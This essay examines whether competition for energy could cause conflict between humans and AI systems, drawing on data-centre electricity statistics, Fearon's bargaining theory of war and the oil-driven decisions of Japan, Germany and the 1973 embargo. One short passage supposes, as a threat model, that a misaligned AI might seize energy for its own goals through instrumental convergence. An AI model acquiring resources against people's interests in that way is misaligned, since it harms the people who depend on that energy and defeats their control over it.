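# Competition for energy as a source of conflict between humans and AI systems

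## Background: how competition for energy can become conflict

AI systems use a quickly growing amount of electricity, mostly in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that can train and run AI models. Homes, factories and hospitals draw on the same power stations and fuels. Some writers on AI safety worry that advanced AI systems might one day compete for energy that people need, perhaps by force. How serious that danger is depends partly on how much energy is involved, and partly on an older question in the study of war, which is why two parties who want the same thing sometimes fight over it instead of dividing it.

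### Energy, power and what data centres use

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time. A 2,000-watt heater that runs for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is one billion kilowatt-hours. One gigawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh. A home that uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year draws one kilowatt on average, so a data centre of 100 megawatts (a tenth of a gigawatt) at full load draws as much power as 100,000 such homes.

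Computer chips in a data centre turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and fans, pumps and chillers use more electricity to remove it. AI chips are packed unusually close together. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households by 2027. An AI data centre's power demand can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are buying batteries.

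The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, equal to a steady draw of about 55 GW. That was about 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of world demand. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported an almost identical earlier projection, slightly more than Japan's total electricity use. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the newest and slightly higher figure of roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, from the agency's scenario based on governments' stated policies.

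These totals cover email, banking and video streaming as well as AI. The AI part is growing fastest. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Demand from all data centres rose by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity demand overall, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

The energy that an AI system needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people keep finding heavier uses. Generating video, or running an AI agent that works through a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Nobody knows how these two trends will combine to affect energy demand, so the IEA's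 *Energy demand from AI* includes three alternative cases alongside its main projection, varying efficiency, uptake and bottlenecks in energy supply.

Data centres can leave a region short of electricity even though their three percent share of world use does not create a global shortage. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that the world will use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, some 5,400 TWh more than in 2025. Data centres would account for roughly 9 percent of that increase, and factories, air conditioners and electric cars would add more. Data-centre demand is concentrated, with the United States, Europe and China accounting for about 85 percent of it. It can also grow faster than supply, because a company can have a data centre running in two or three years, while new power stations and transmission lines usually take longer.

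### Four kinds of competition

Two parties compete for a resource when both want it, the supply is limited, and what one uses the other cannot. Prices, rules or force can settle the competition. It becomes conflict when a party tries to settle it by force or coercion rather than by buying, bargaining or voting. The phrase "competing with AI for energy" is used for at least four different situations, which differ in who the parties are and whether anyone uses force.

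Data centres already bid against households and other businesses for electricity on the same grid. The technology companies bidding have a lot to spend, and five of them now invest more each year than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to the IEA. States could also fight over what AI needs, such as fuel, power plants or the data centres themselves. In both cases AI raises the stakes, but the parties on each side are human. A family with a higher bill has a quarrel with a utility, a regulator or a technology company, and a government that seizes a gas field has taken it from another government.

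In one scenario, still hypothetical, AI systems might come to do most of the work in an economy, and companies that run on them might buy so much energy that ordinary people could no longer afford enough. This could happen without anyone breaking a law. Whether AI would count as a party to the conflict depends partly on who owns the companies, since people might still own them while AI systems bid for the energy.

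Finally, an AI system might take energy for its own goals. This worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. It usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as energy and computing power, because those help with almost any goal. This is the only one of these situations in which the AI itself could have a reason to fight people, though wanting energy does not by itself give it one.

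### The bargaining model of war

The standard way to think about that gap comes from political science. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) points out that war destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of the spoils a war would produce. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from making a deal, not just that each side hoped to gain from fighting.

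In Fearon's illustration, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each person more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The general version needs only two numbers. Call the prize 1, let A win a war with chance p, and let war destroy a share d of the prize. Then:

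- A accepts any share above p(1 − d), which is what A can expect from fighting.
- B accepts any share for A below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which leaves B with at least what B can expect from fighting.

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A's limit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Every split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both sides. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. (Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the model to AI, misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d); with these numbers that is also 0.4, and the range would vanish.)

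The width of the range is always d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Unequal strength moves the range but doesn't narrow it. If A would win nine times in ten, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, and B gets between 0.08 and 0.28 without fighting. Such a deal is peaceful but unfair, and a weak party can lose nearly everything in this model without a war.

The same reasoning applies outside disputes between states. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, introduces it with a lawsuit in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. A customer who slipped in a shop has a 60 percent chance of winning $40,000 from the owner, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner would lose $34,000, so both can expect to do better with any settlement between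 those amounts. Hendrycks uses "conflict" broadly, to include trials as well as wars.

Fearon's model leaves out leaders who misjudge the harm of war through bias, and leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer. He thinks both are important in practice, but he asks what could make even careful, self-interested parties fight. He gives three reasons: they misjudge each other's strength, they cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or the thing they want cannot be divided.

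### Why deals fail

Misjudged strength is the easiest cause to show with numbers. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. Each then values war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize and refuses anything less, but the two demands add up to 1.12, more than the whole prize. With milder optimism, a deal is still possible. If each side puts its chance at 0.6, each demands only 0.48, which leaves a narrow range of splits that both would accept.

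Each side gets a better deal by looking stronger than it is, so neither can trust what the other says about its strength, and they can't solve the problem just by sharing information. Fearon treats this incentive to bluff as the real cause of the failure to reach a deal. Hendrycks suggests Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a possible example, since Vladimir Putin reportedly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would resist. Fearon is less sure how often leaders reason this way about military strength. If they did, an opponent's tough stand should make them less confident of winning, and he knew of no clear example of that from any international crisis.

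Indivisible goods are the weakest item on the list, at least for energy. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but in principle the loser can accept money or a concession on something else, or the two sides can draw lots. Fearon notes that the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that a bargaining range remains even when the good cannot be split. Few goods are easier to divide than oil, which is sold by the barrel, or electricity, which is sold by the kilowatt-hour. Hendrycks's example of an indivisible good is a powerful AI training system that would let its holder dominate the world. Rivals who shared out its computing power might each end up no better off than before. It can be argued that such a system is indivisible, but it is much harder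 to argue this about the electricity it runs on.

The remaining explanation is a commitment problem, where a deal both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers with no sheriff to stop them. Both would rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, each side needs at least 0.56 of what is in dispute to hold its fire. Those shares add up to more than the whole, as they did for the two optimists, though here neither side has made a mistake. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have started many wars. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of deals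 both sides would accept, which makes other bargaining problems more likely to end in war.

### A power shift, worked through

A commitment problem can also arise because one side is getting weaker. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war, and it can make a deal fail even when the two parties understand each other perfectly.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year for ten years. War destroys a fifth of it, as before, and the winner keeps the rest for the whole period. A's probability of winning a war is 0.5 in the first year and 0.2 from the second year on, and both sides know this.

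If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.0. If A waits, B can offer it at most everything in the first year, which is worth 1. From the second year A is weak and would accept any share above 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 rather than fight, so B has no reason to offer more. Nine years at 0.16 come to 1.44. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.44 = 2.44 to A, which is less than the 4.0 it expects from fighting now, so A fights.

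B loses by this too. War is worth 4.0 to each side, while a binding promise to split the prize equally every year would have given each 5. B would gladly make that promise, but A knows that B can do better by breaking it once the second year comes, and no court could hold B to it. Fearon's general point is that the declining side may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, as its oil stocks ran down under an embargo, was somewhat similar.

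The result depends heavily on how far and how fast A declines. If A's chance fell only to 0.42, waiting would be worth slightly more than 4.0 and A would keep the peace. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 were instead spread evenly over the ten years, A's chance in the second year would still be about 0.47. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.47, or about 4.4, and the same comparison would favour peace in every later year. In Powell's analysis, too, the shifts in power that can break bargaining down are large and rapid.

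The rising side can also make itself safer by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Where no such arrangement is possible, fear of decline can help cause a war, though it is rarely the only cause. German leaders in 1914 dreaded the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon judges that this made them much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

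### Resources and scarcity

Energy fits this account well because parties compete for it and can also use it to become stronger. Hendrycks gives this dual role as the reason resources create commitment problems. Two parties might agree to share a resource to avoid war, but neither can credibly promise to use its share only for peaceful purposes, because each could turn its share into military power. Sharing the resource may therefore shift the balance of power and cause the agreement to fail.

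Fearon makes the same argument about territory. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon's argument applies only when even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of victory, a restriction that matters a great deal for energy. If the parties can hand over the strategic good in small pieces, they can keep adjusting the balance between them, and war need not follow.

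Suppliers deliver oil and electricity in small amounts and can stop deliveries. But whoever takes control of an oil field or a strait gains lasting power over everyone else's supply. Disputes over who controls such places should therefore be more dangerous than disputes over how much energy anyone may buy.

AI makes future strength hard to predict. Hendrycks points out that nobody knows how capable future systems will be, and that a state may see a reason to fight early if it expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. The same uncertainty makes misjudgements of strength more likely. He assumes that no higher authority can enforce contracts, which is roughly true between states. But a data-centre company and the households on its grid share a regulator and a court system, so promises between them can be binding even when their disputes are bitter.

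Scarcity alone makes no difference in the formula. With half as much oil, the two sides would still prefer the same range of splits to war. Hendrycks therefore discusses scarcity under "Factors Outside of Bargaining Theory", along with inequality, which he calls highly predictive of conflict. His evidence is mostly about crime. For instance, poor American households are about three times as likely as well-off ones to be victims of violent crime. He emphasizes relative deprivation, people's sense of having less than others, because it could persist even if AI made everyone richer. These findings concern people living in one society, so they are weak evidence about wars between states, and weaker still about conflict between people and machines.

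Hendrycks also argues that abundance would not last, because natural selection can favour those who keep acquiring resources over those who are content, status is always scarce, and growing production will need ever more resources. He bases the last claim on Say's law, an old economic principle that supply creates its own demand. That support is shaky, because the law is about whether goods find buyers and has little bearing on how much energy it takes to make them. Still, AI's own record is a fair example of his point, since its total energy use has risen even though the energy needed per task has fallen sharply.

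Scarcity can also cause war inside the model if a party has a minimum it cannot do without. In the earlier even contest, war destroys a fifth of the prize and B will concede at most 0.6. If A needs 0.7 of the available oil to keep its economy running, and anything less is close to worthless, then no deal that B would accept is any use to A. War, however, gives A an even chance of winning 0.8, which is enough. If the supply doubles, A's minimum falls to 0.35 of the total, and every split in the old range covers it.

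Fearon rules this out by assuming that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and he compares those who do to compulsive gamblers. But desperate people can become willing to gamble, and energy probably has a floor, a level of supply below which hospitals, water pumps and winter heating stop working. The floor depends on substitution, the replacement of a scarce resource with another source, supplier or technology. A country that can burn coal when the oil stops, or buy oil from someone else, can live with a smaller share of the disputed supply and has less reason to gamble on a war for it.

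## Japan and Germany in the Second World War: fighting to escape an oil shortage

Japan's attack on the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in December 1941 is probably the best-known case of a country going to war because it was running out of energy. Surviving papers from the meetings at which its leaders made the decision show what part the oil estimates played. Germany was short of oil too, but it had already been at war for almost three years when it sent an army to the Caucasus in 1942 to get some.

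### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan had very little oil of its own. It imported about 90 percent of what it used, mainly from the United States, according to *World War II* on Histclo, an amateur history site. Most of its other imports came from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

Foreigners did not know how much oil Japan had in reserve. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) gives estimates of total stocks that the American naval attaché in Tokyo collected that summer, which ranged from 6 million to 10.8 million tons. (A ton of crude oil is a little over seven barrels.) He thought the higher figure was nearer the truth. A Dutch informant told him that Japan was using about 5 million tons of crude a year. The Japanese government's own figure that autumn was 8.4 million tons in storage, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military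 Strategy*, a study that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army after the war. That would last about 20 months at the rate the Dutch informant gave.

Japan was already using much of the oil in the war it had started in China. It had been fighting there since July 1937 and could neither win nor bring itself to leave. In *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, Louis Morton describes the oil shortage as both the main problem for the officers preparing for a wider war and their reason for preparing. The army wanted an empire in Asia, and the countries most opposed to that empire controlled the oil it would need.

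### From Indochina to the embargo

In September 1940 Japan opened talks with the Dutch colonial authorities about an assured supply of oil. That month it also signed the Tripartite Pact, an alliance with Germany, which had occupied the Netherlands in May. The Dutch government was in exile in London and depended on Britain, so it had little reason to supply an ally of Germany. The talks collapsed on 18 June 1941.

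Two weeks later, at a conference in the Emperor's presence, Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern French Indochina. They hoped that bases there would frighten the Dutch into selling oil, according to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, another study in the same series. They also resolved to go ahead despite the risk of war with Britain and America.

On 24 July, President Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it agreed to make the colony neutral. He also hinted at an oil embargo. Japan went ahead with the occupation, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of Admiral Harold Stark, his chief of naval operations. Britain and the Dutch supported the freeze. It left Japan without the dollars to pay for oil, so it worked as a blockade. On 1 August, the United States announced a ban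 on oil exports to "aggressor countries", according to JACAR, a Japanese government archive.

*Shift of Emphasis* describes the embargo as a complete surprise to both the Japanese government and the high command, while *Period of Tension* says that they had put the chance of a break in trade at fifty-fifty or lower. Either way, they had badly misjudged how the United States would respond to a move meant to secure Dutch oil, and Japan lost its American oil as well.

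### How the estimates entered the decision

Within days, Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough fuel for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised giving up the German alliance and coming to terms with the United States.

The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (29 July 1941) was gloomier. It compared stocks with what military operations would need, and found that Japan would have to obtain new aviation fuel within one to five months, heavy oil within six weeks and light oil within about ten days. These figures left out supplies the armed forces already held, so they overstate the shortage. Despite the projected shortages, the board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, urged the government to make its final decision "without hesitation".

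He spoke again at the conference of 6 September, which set early October as the deadline for diplomacy. According to *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (Suzuki, 1941), the reserve of liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict rationing. If Japan seized the southern territories within three or four months, some oil would arrive after about six months, and Japan could make full use of the fields after two years. Admiral Nagano now argued that delay was dangerous, warning in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (Nagano, 1941) that oil stocks were shrinking daily and that American forces would be hard to oppose by late 1942. But he also said that Japan had no means of invading the enemy or breaking the enemy's will to fight.

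These estimates disagree. Suzuki's date implies nine or ten months of fuel, while the October stock figure implies about twice that at the rate of use the Dutch informant gave. Suzuki may again have left out the fuel in the military's own tanks, or allowed for heavier use. The officials who supplied the most alarming numbers were often pressing for a quick decision. But even the longest estimate was only about two years, and no one at these meetings could say where the next supply would come from without a deal or a war.

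On 30 October Suzuki presented a fuller forecast of what would happen if Japan went to war in December. The last two columns below are his figures for supply from the captured fields and for stocks left at the end of each year. The amount used is calculated from them by subtraction, ignoring the small amount Japan produced at home.

| Year of war | Oil used (million tons) | Oil from the south (million tons) | Stock at year's end (million tons) |
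|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.7 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| Second | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| Third | 4.75 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

So war would make the shortage worse for two years before easing it. If Japan went to war early, its oil would barely last through the second year, with 150,000 tons, or about eleven days' supply, left at the end. Suzuki also considered waiting until March, while Japan kept using oil at home and in its preparations. In that case, he said, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year, and Japan could not continue the war.

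By then General Hideki Tojo had replaced Prince Fumimaro Konoye, a civilian, as prime minister. Konoye had wanted to keep negotiating, but the chiefs of staff had demanded a decision by 15 October, and Tojo, then his war minister, had refused to make concessions on China. On 1 and 2 November the new government debated whether to wait, attack at once, or negotiate while preparing to attack. The best account is *Testimony by War Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, though Tojo was on trial for his life when he gave it and had good reason to make the war look forced on him.

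Those who wanted to wait proposed making oil from coal. Their opponents replied that Japan needed at least 4 million tons of synthetic oil a year, and that building the plants would take four to seven years even if much of the munitions industry stopped work, while the navy and air force would run out of fuel within two. Those at the meeting decided to negotiate and prepare for war at the same time, with a new deadline at the end of November. After the last talks failed, a conference on 1 December approved the war, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines and Malaya within a week.

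### Why Pearl Harbor, when the oil was in the Indies

Japan attacked Hawaii, which has no oil, although the wells it wanted were in Borneo, Sumatra and Java. Its planners had considered whether they could fight only the Dutch, or only the Dutch and the British. *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), a record of meetings in late October, records their conclusion that this was impossible. They assumed that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had agreed to stand together. They also expected the United States to fight for its influence in the region and for the rubber and tin it bought there.

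Japanese ships carrying troops south, and later tankers carrying oil north, would pass the Philippines, an American possession with air and naval bases. The army at first favoured a route through Malaya that would have left the Philippines until last and perhaps kept the United States out of the war for a while. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines could cut the route at any time and were growing stronger. In August the two services agreed to attack Malaya and the Philippines at the same time.

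Once the plan included war with the United States, the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor became the greatest threat to it. In January 1941, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, had told his staff to study an air attack there. War games in September gave an even chance of finding the American fleet in Hawaiian waters, according to *Operational Plans of the Japanese Navy against the United States*. A successful surprise attack might sink two-thirds of the large warships in port, with the loss of two or three Japanese aircraft carriers. The naval staff wanted the carriers for the southern invasion, and agreed to the attack only after the army promised more aircraft for Malaya and Yamamoto threatened to resign.

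Morton found no sign that Japan planned to invade the United States or defeat it completely. Japan meant to seize the south, fortify a ring of islands around it and then negotiate. Japan never tested the belief that the United States would fight for the Dutch. *Conclusions Reached After Study* acknowledges that the Americans might not enter the war at once, but Japan's planners were unwilling to let them choose when.

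### Was it a power shift?

By some measures, Japan's strength relative to its opponents was falling, much as A's chance of winning fell in the earlier power-shift example. According to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, the Japanese navy's usable fleet was about 75 percent as strong as the American one at the end of 1941, and the navy expected this to drop to about 50 percent in 1943 and to 30 percent or less in 1944. The navy planned to build 4,000 aircraft in 1942 and expected the Americans to build 47,900. The Western garrisons in Japan's path were also growing. The Japanese army's chief of staff reported that Malaya had about eight times as many troops as before the European war, and the Philippines about four times.

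Japan's share of the two fleets' combined strength can serve as a crude substitute for its probability of victory, which nobody in Tokyo wrote down. That share is 0.43 when Japan has 75 percent of American strength and 0.33 when it has 50 percent. With the other numbers from the example (a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, a fifth of it lost to war), fighting at once is worth 0.43 × 0.8 × 10, or about 3.4. If the share fell all the way to 0.33 after one year, waiting would be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.33, which is also about 3.4. Considering the shipbuilding race alone, fighting at once and waiting were therefore worth about the same, and since the navy expected the fall to take until 1943, waiting was slightly better.

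The oil embargo changes this result because it turned Japan's gradual decline into a sudden one. In November, military leaders argued that after December the weather would rule out landings for a year. After waiting that year, Japan would have had about 3.4 million tons of oil left, based on the October stock figure and the 1941 rate of use. That was roughly half of what it expected to burn in the first year of a war. A fleet without enough fuel to sail has almost no chance of winning, and if Japan's chance fell to nearly zero after a year, waiting was worth little more than 1.

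That explains why Japan's leaders thought they had to fight then or not at all, but it does much less to show that fighting then was worth the risk. In the example, a war settles the dispute immediately and the winner keeps the prize. Japan's planners expected a long war, and the decline they forecast would continue while they fought it. Navy Minister Shigetaro Shimada told his colleagues on 1 November that he could not be confident of victory if the war went into a third year. Nagano said much the same three days later.

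These statements better fit the other route to war described earlier, in which a country fights to secure a minimum it cannot do without. Japan's leaders believed they needed about 4 million tons of oil a year to remain a military power. Peace on the terms available would eventually leave them with far less, while a war might secure that amount. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Emperor's advisory council, warned at the last conference that a long war would be extremely difficult, but said he was compelled to agree because there was no alternative.

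### The deals on offer

Japan had alternatives, but each required it to give up something its army refused to part with. In August Konoye proposed meeting Roosevelt in person. The Americans wanted agreement on the main issues first, and Tojo had accepted the meeting only on condition that Konoye use it to press for expansion. In September Japan drew up "minimum demands" that the United States and Britain stop helping China, stop reinforcing their bases in the region and resume trade. In return Japan offered not to use Indochina as a base for attacks on any country except China, to leave Indochina once there was peace, and to respect the neutrality of the Philippines.

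Japan made two last proposals in November. Under Plan A it would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement, but keep some in the north and on the island of Hainan for a "suitable period", which informally meant about 25 years. The Americans rejected this as too vague. Under the narrower Plan B, Japan would leave southern Indochina immediately. In return, the United States would sell it oil, help it get supplies from the Dutch and do nothing to hinder its efforts to make peace with China, which in practice meant ending American aid to the Chinese government. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, thought that accepting Plan B would be close to surrender.

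Hull and his colleagues then drafted a temporary truce of their own. American commanders liked the idea because even a few months of peace would let them finish their defences in the Philippines. The Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek protested bitterly, and Churchill sent a cable supporting him. Hull dropped the truce and on 26 November gave Japan terms that required it to leave all of China and Indochina. Japanese leaders weren't sure whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had held since 1931. When Hara asked, the foreign minister replied that he did not know but thought it did.

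Japan and the United States failed to reach a deal mostly because of China, not oil. The United States could have sold oil by the month, in amounts tied to how many troops Japan withdrew, and several of the proposals moved in that direction. Tojo told his colleagues on 12 October that the greatest difficulty was the stationing of troops abroad. According to JACAR, Foreign Minister Teijiro Toyoda thought there was still room for agreement. On 14 October, Konoye begged Tojo to give in for a time and avoid a war with America, but Tojo refused.

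Distrust made a compromise harder. Japan suspected that the United States was drawing out the talks while it built up its forces, and some American officers did value a truce for that reason. The United States feared that Japan would take the oil, store it and attack later. This was a commitment problem on both sides, because neither could convince the other that it would not use a deal to prepare for war. American uncertainty about Japan's intentions was less of an obstacle than usual, because the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic code and knew that Plan B was its final offer.

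Japan captured the oil fields. It obtained about 11 million barrels from the Indies in 1942, or roughly 1.5 million tons, according to an American wartime estimate. That was well above Suzuki's forecast for the first year, but the oil still had to cross 3,000 miles of sea. Japanese planners had expected new ships to make up for those they lost, but by the end of the war's second year losses exceeded construction. American submarines increasingly hunted the tankers, and the shortage at home continued.

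### Germany's fuel

Germany entered the war less dependent than Japan on a single foreign supplier. It had some oil of its own, access to the large fields in Romania and, above all, a synthetic fuel industry. Most of the industry's plants made petrol by combining coal with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, an expensive process that a country with plenty of coal and little oil could justify in wartime. The plants supplied nearly all of the German air force's petrol.

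It was still not enough. Admiral James Foggo, in his foreword to Goralski and Freeburg (2021), *Oil & War*, recalls that General Heinz Guderian's tanks ran out of petrol on the way to Vienna in 1938, during the unopposed annexation of Austria. A wartime article in Time estimated that German-dominated Europe might produce 100 million barrels of oil in 1941, including 30 million of synthetic petrol, and would need at least 115 million even after deep cuts in civilian use. The article also cited an estimate that Germany had about 33 million barrels in reserve when the war began. That reserve would have covered the gap for a little over two years. These were outsiders' guesses, but they suggest that Germany's shortage was much less sudden than Japan's.

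Oil is not an obvious explanation for Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, although the Soviet fields in the Caucasus were among the richest in the world. Hitler had written about conquering land in the east and destroying the Soviet state since the 1920s, and the invasion cut off Germany's supply of Soviet oil, which had continued until that day. Japanese officials studying the war that October understood German leaders to be saying that communism must be completely overthrown and that the campaign would be meaningless unless it dealt a fatal blow. They also expected Germany to take the Caucasus oil fields soon, as a step towards the Near East.

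Oil may have added to Hitler's reasons for invading the Soviet Union. Stalin could have stopped oil deliveries to Germany at any time, and in 1940 Soviet troops had moved closer to the Romanian oil fields by annexing Bessarabia. Because Germany depended on this oil, Hitler might well have feared that leverage. But Germany would probably have invaded even with ample oil, given how long Hitler had wanted this war and how he fought it, with mass murder and plans for settlement.

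Oil had a much clearer influence on where the German army went. In August 1941 Hitler ordered his generals to put the south ahead of Moscow, partly to cut off the Red Army's oil. By the spring of 1942 Germany had failed to defeat the Soviet Union in one campaign, was also at war with the United States, and its fuel shortage had worsened. Hitler made the Caucasus the main objective of the summer offensive. His armies were to take Maikop, the nearest oil field, then Grozny, and finally Baku, the Caspian port that produced most of the Soviet Union's oil.

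German troops reached Maikop on 9 August 1942. Germany had trained special units to capture oil installations intact and repair them, which had worked in earlier campaigns, but at Maikop the retreating Soviets had wrecked the wells and removed or destroyed the equipment. By January 1943 the Germans were getting no more than about 70 barrels a day from the field, while German-held Europe needed about 315,000 on the 1941 estimate. The army never reached Grozny or Baku. It had long supply lines, mountains ahead of it and too little fuel, and Hitler had sent a large part of the German force towards Stalingrad at the same time. After the Soviets surrounded the force at Stalingrad in November, the troops in the Caucasus had to retreat or be cut off.

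Germany therefore still depended on Romanian oil facilities and on its own coal-based fuel plants, which were large, fixed targets. American bombers began a sustained campaign against the synthetic fuel plants in May 1944. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, the plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the campaign to 17,000 tons in September. Their output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. German factories were still producing large numbers of fighter aircraft, but the air force had little fuel to fly them or train pilots. When the army attacked in the Ardennes that December, it counted on capturing Allied fuel and ran short when it failed to do so.

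Before the bombing, the German industry was producing fuel at a rate of about 3.8 million tons a year, almost exactly the amount Japan's leaders decided they could not wait for. Germany had started building in earnest years before the war, when it could still import equipment and did not have to finish within two years.

### Did oil cause these wars?

Emily Meierding, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2021) that countries do not start major wars to obtain oil. Invading and occupying territory is expensive, other states may retaliate, and the oil companies whose skill and money the fields require may stay away. She treats Japan's drive south and Germany's drive on the Caucasus as oil campaigns, meaning attacks on oil regions by states already fighting for other reasons.

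This describes Germany well. By 1942 the Soviet Union was already fighting Germany, so an advance on Baku could hardly provoke it further, and the threat of retaliation, normally a strong deterrent, no longer applied. The other difficulties were as great as one would expect from Meierding's account. Germany had to mount an invasion, and the wells in the field it captured were blocked.

Japan fits Meierding's argument less well. It was already at war with China and needed much of its oil for that war, so it is fair to call its shortage a product of earlier aggression. But in the summer of 1941 it was at peace with the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, the three countries it attacked in December. Meierding expects the prospect of retaliation to deter states, but Japan's leaders discussed it at length, considered it the worst feature of the plan and still went ahead.

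The best reply to her is that without the embargo Japan would not have attacked when it did. Until March 1941 the navy had made only a very rough study of a full war against Britain and the United States. The army and navy agreed on a strategy within about three weeks of the asset freeze. From then on, the case for war in 1941 rather than 1942 or 1943 relied heavily on how little oil was left. The navy, which used the most oil, had been more reluctant than the army to fight. If American tankers had kept arriving, Konoye would have been in a stronger position and the generals would have lacked their most effective argument for a deadline.

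Some evidence suggests that Japan might have gone to war even without the oil embargo. Japanese troops began training for tropical warfare in December 1940, Yamamoto started work on the Pearl Harbor plan the following month, and the conference of 2 July 1941 accepted the risk of war before the embargo began. Growing American strength and the approaching bad weather also gave Japan reasons to act quickly. Without an embargo, war in December 1941 seems unlikely, but a later war was quite possible, perhaps if Germany had defeated the Soviet Union or Britain.

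Part of Meierding's argument survives this reply. She denies that states go to war because they want to own more oil, and Japan had spent most of a year trying to buy it. The Japanese case shows that a country which loses most of its supply at once, with no substitute in time, may attack even when its own leaders doubt they can win. Japan could have escaped the shortage by leaving China, which is roughly what Konoye asked Tojo to consider on 14 October. The army judged that withdrawal would be worse than a war with the United States.

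## The oil embargo of 1973–74: a severe shortage without a war for oil

Looking only at shortages that ended in war would make shortage seem more dangerous than it is. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, a country far better able to fight for oil than Japan had been in 1941. Some American officials talked about seizing oil fields. The United States did not invade, and the producers lifted the embargo after five months of negotiation.

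### The cuts and the embargo

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in 1967. Eleven days later, Arab oil exporters announced a series of production cuts to pressure Israel's supporters. When President Nixon then asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid to Israel, Saudi Arabia and other producers stopped all oil shipments to the United States. They also cut off the Netherlands, Portugal and South Africa, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo*.

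The production cuts did more harm than the embargo, because they left less oil for everyone. The economist James Hamilton calculates in *Historical Oil Shocks* that the Arab producers pumped 4.4 million barrels a day less in November than in September, a loss of 7.5 percent of world output. Iran and others produced more, but replaced only a small part of the loss. The economist Lutz Kilian thinks Hamilton's figure is too high, because Saudi and Kuwaiti output had been unusually large in September and would have fallen somewhat anyway. *Oil Shock of 1973-74*, a short history by Michael Corbett for the Federal Reserve, reports that the price of a barrel rose from $2.90 before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974. The price stayed high after the embargo ended.

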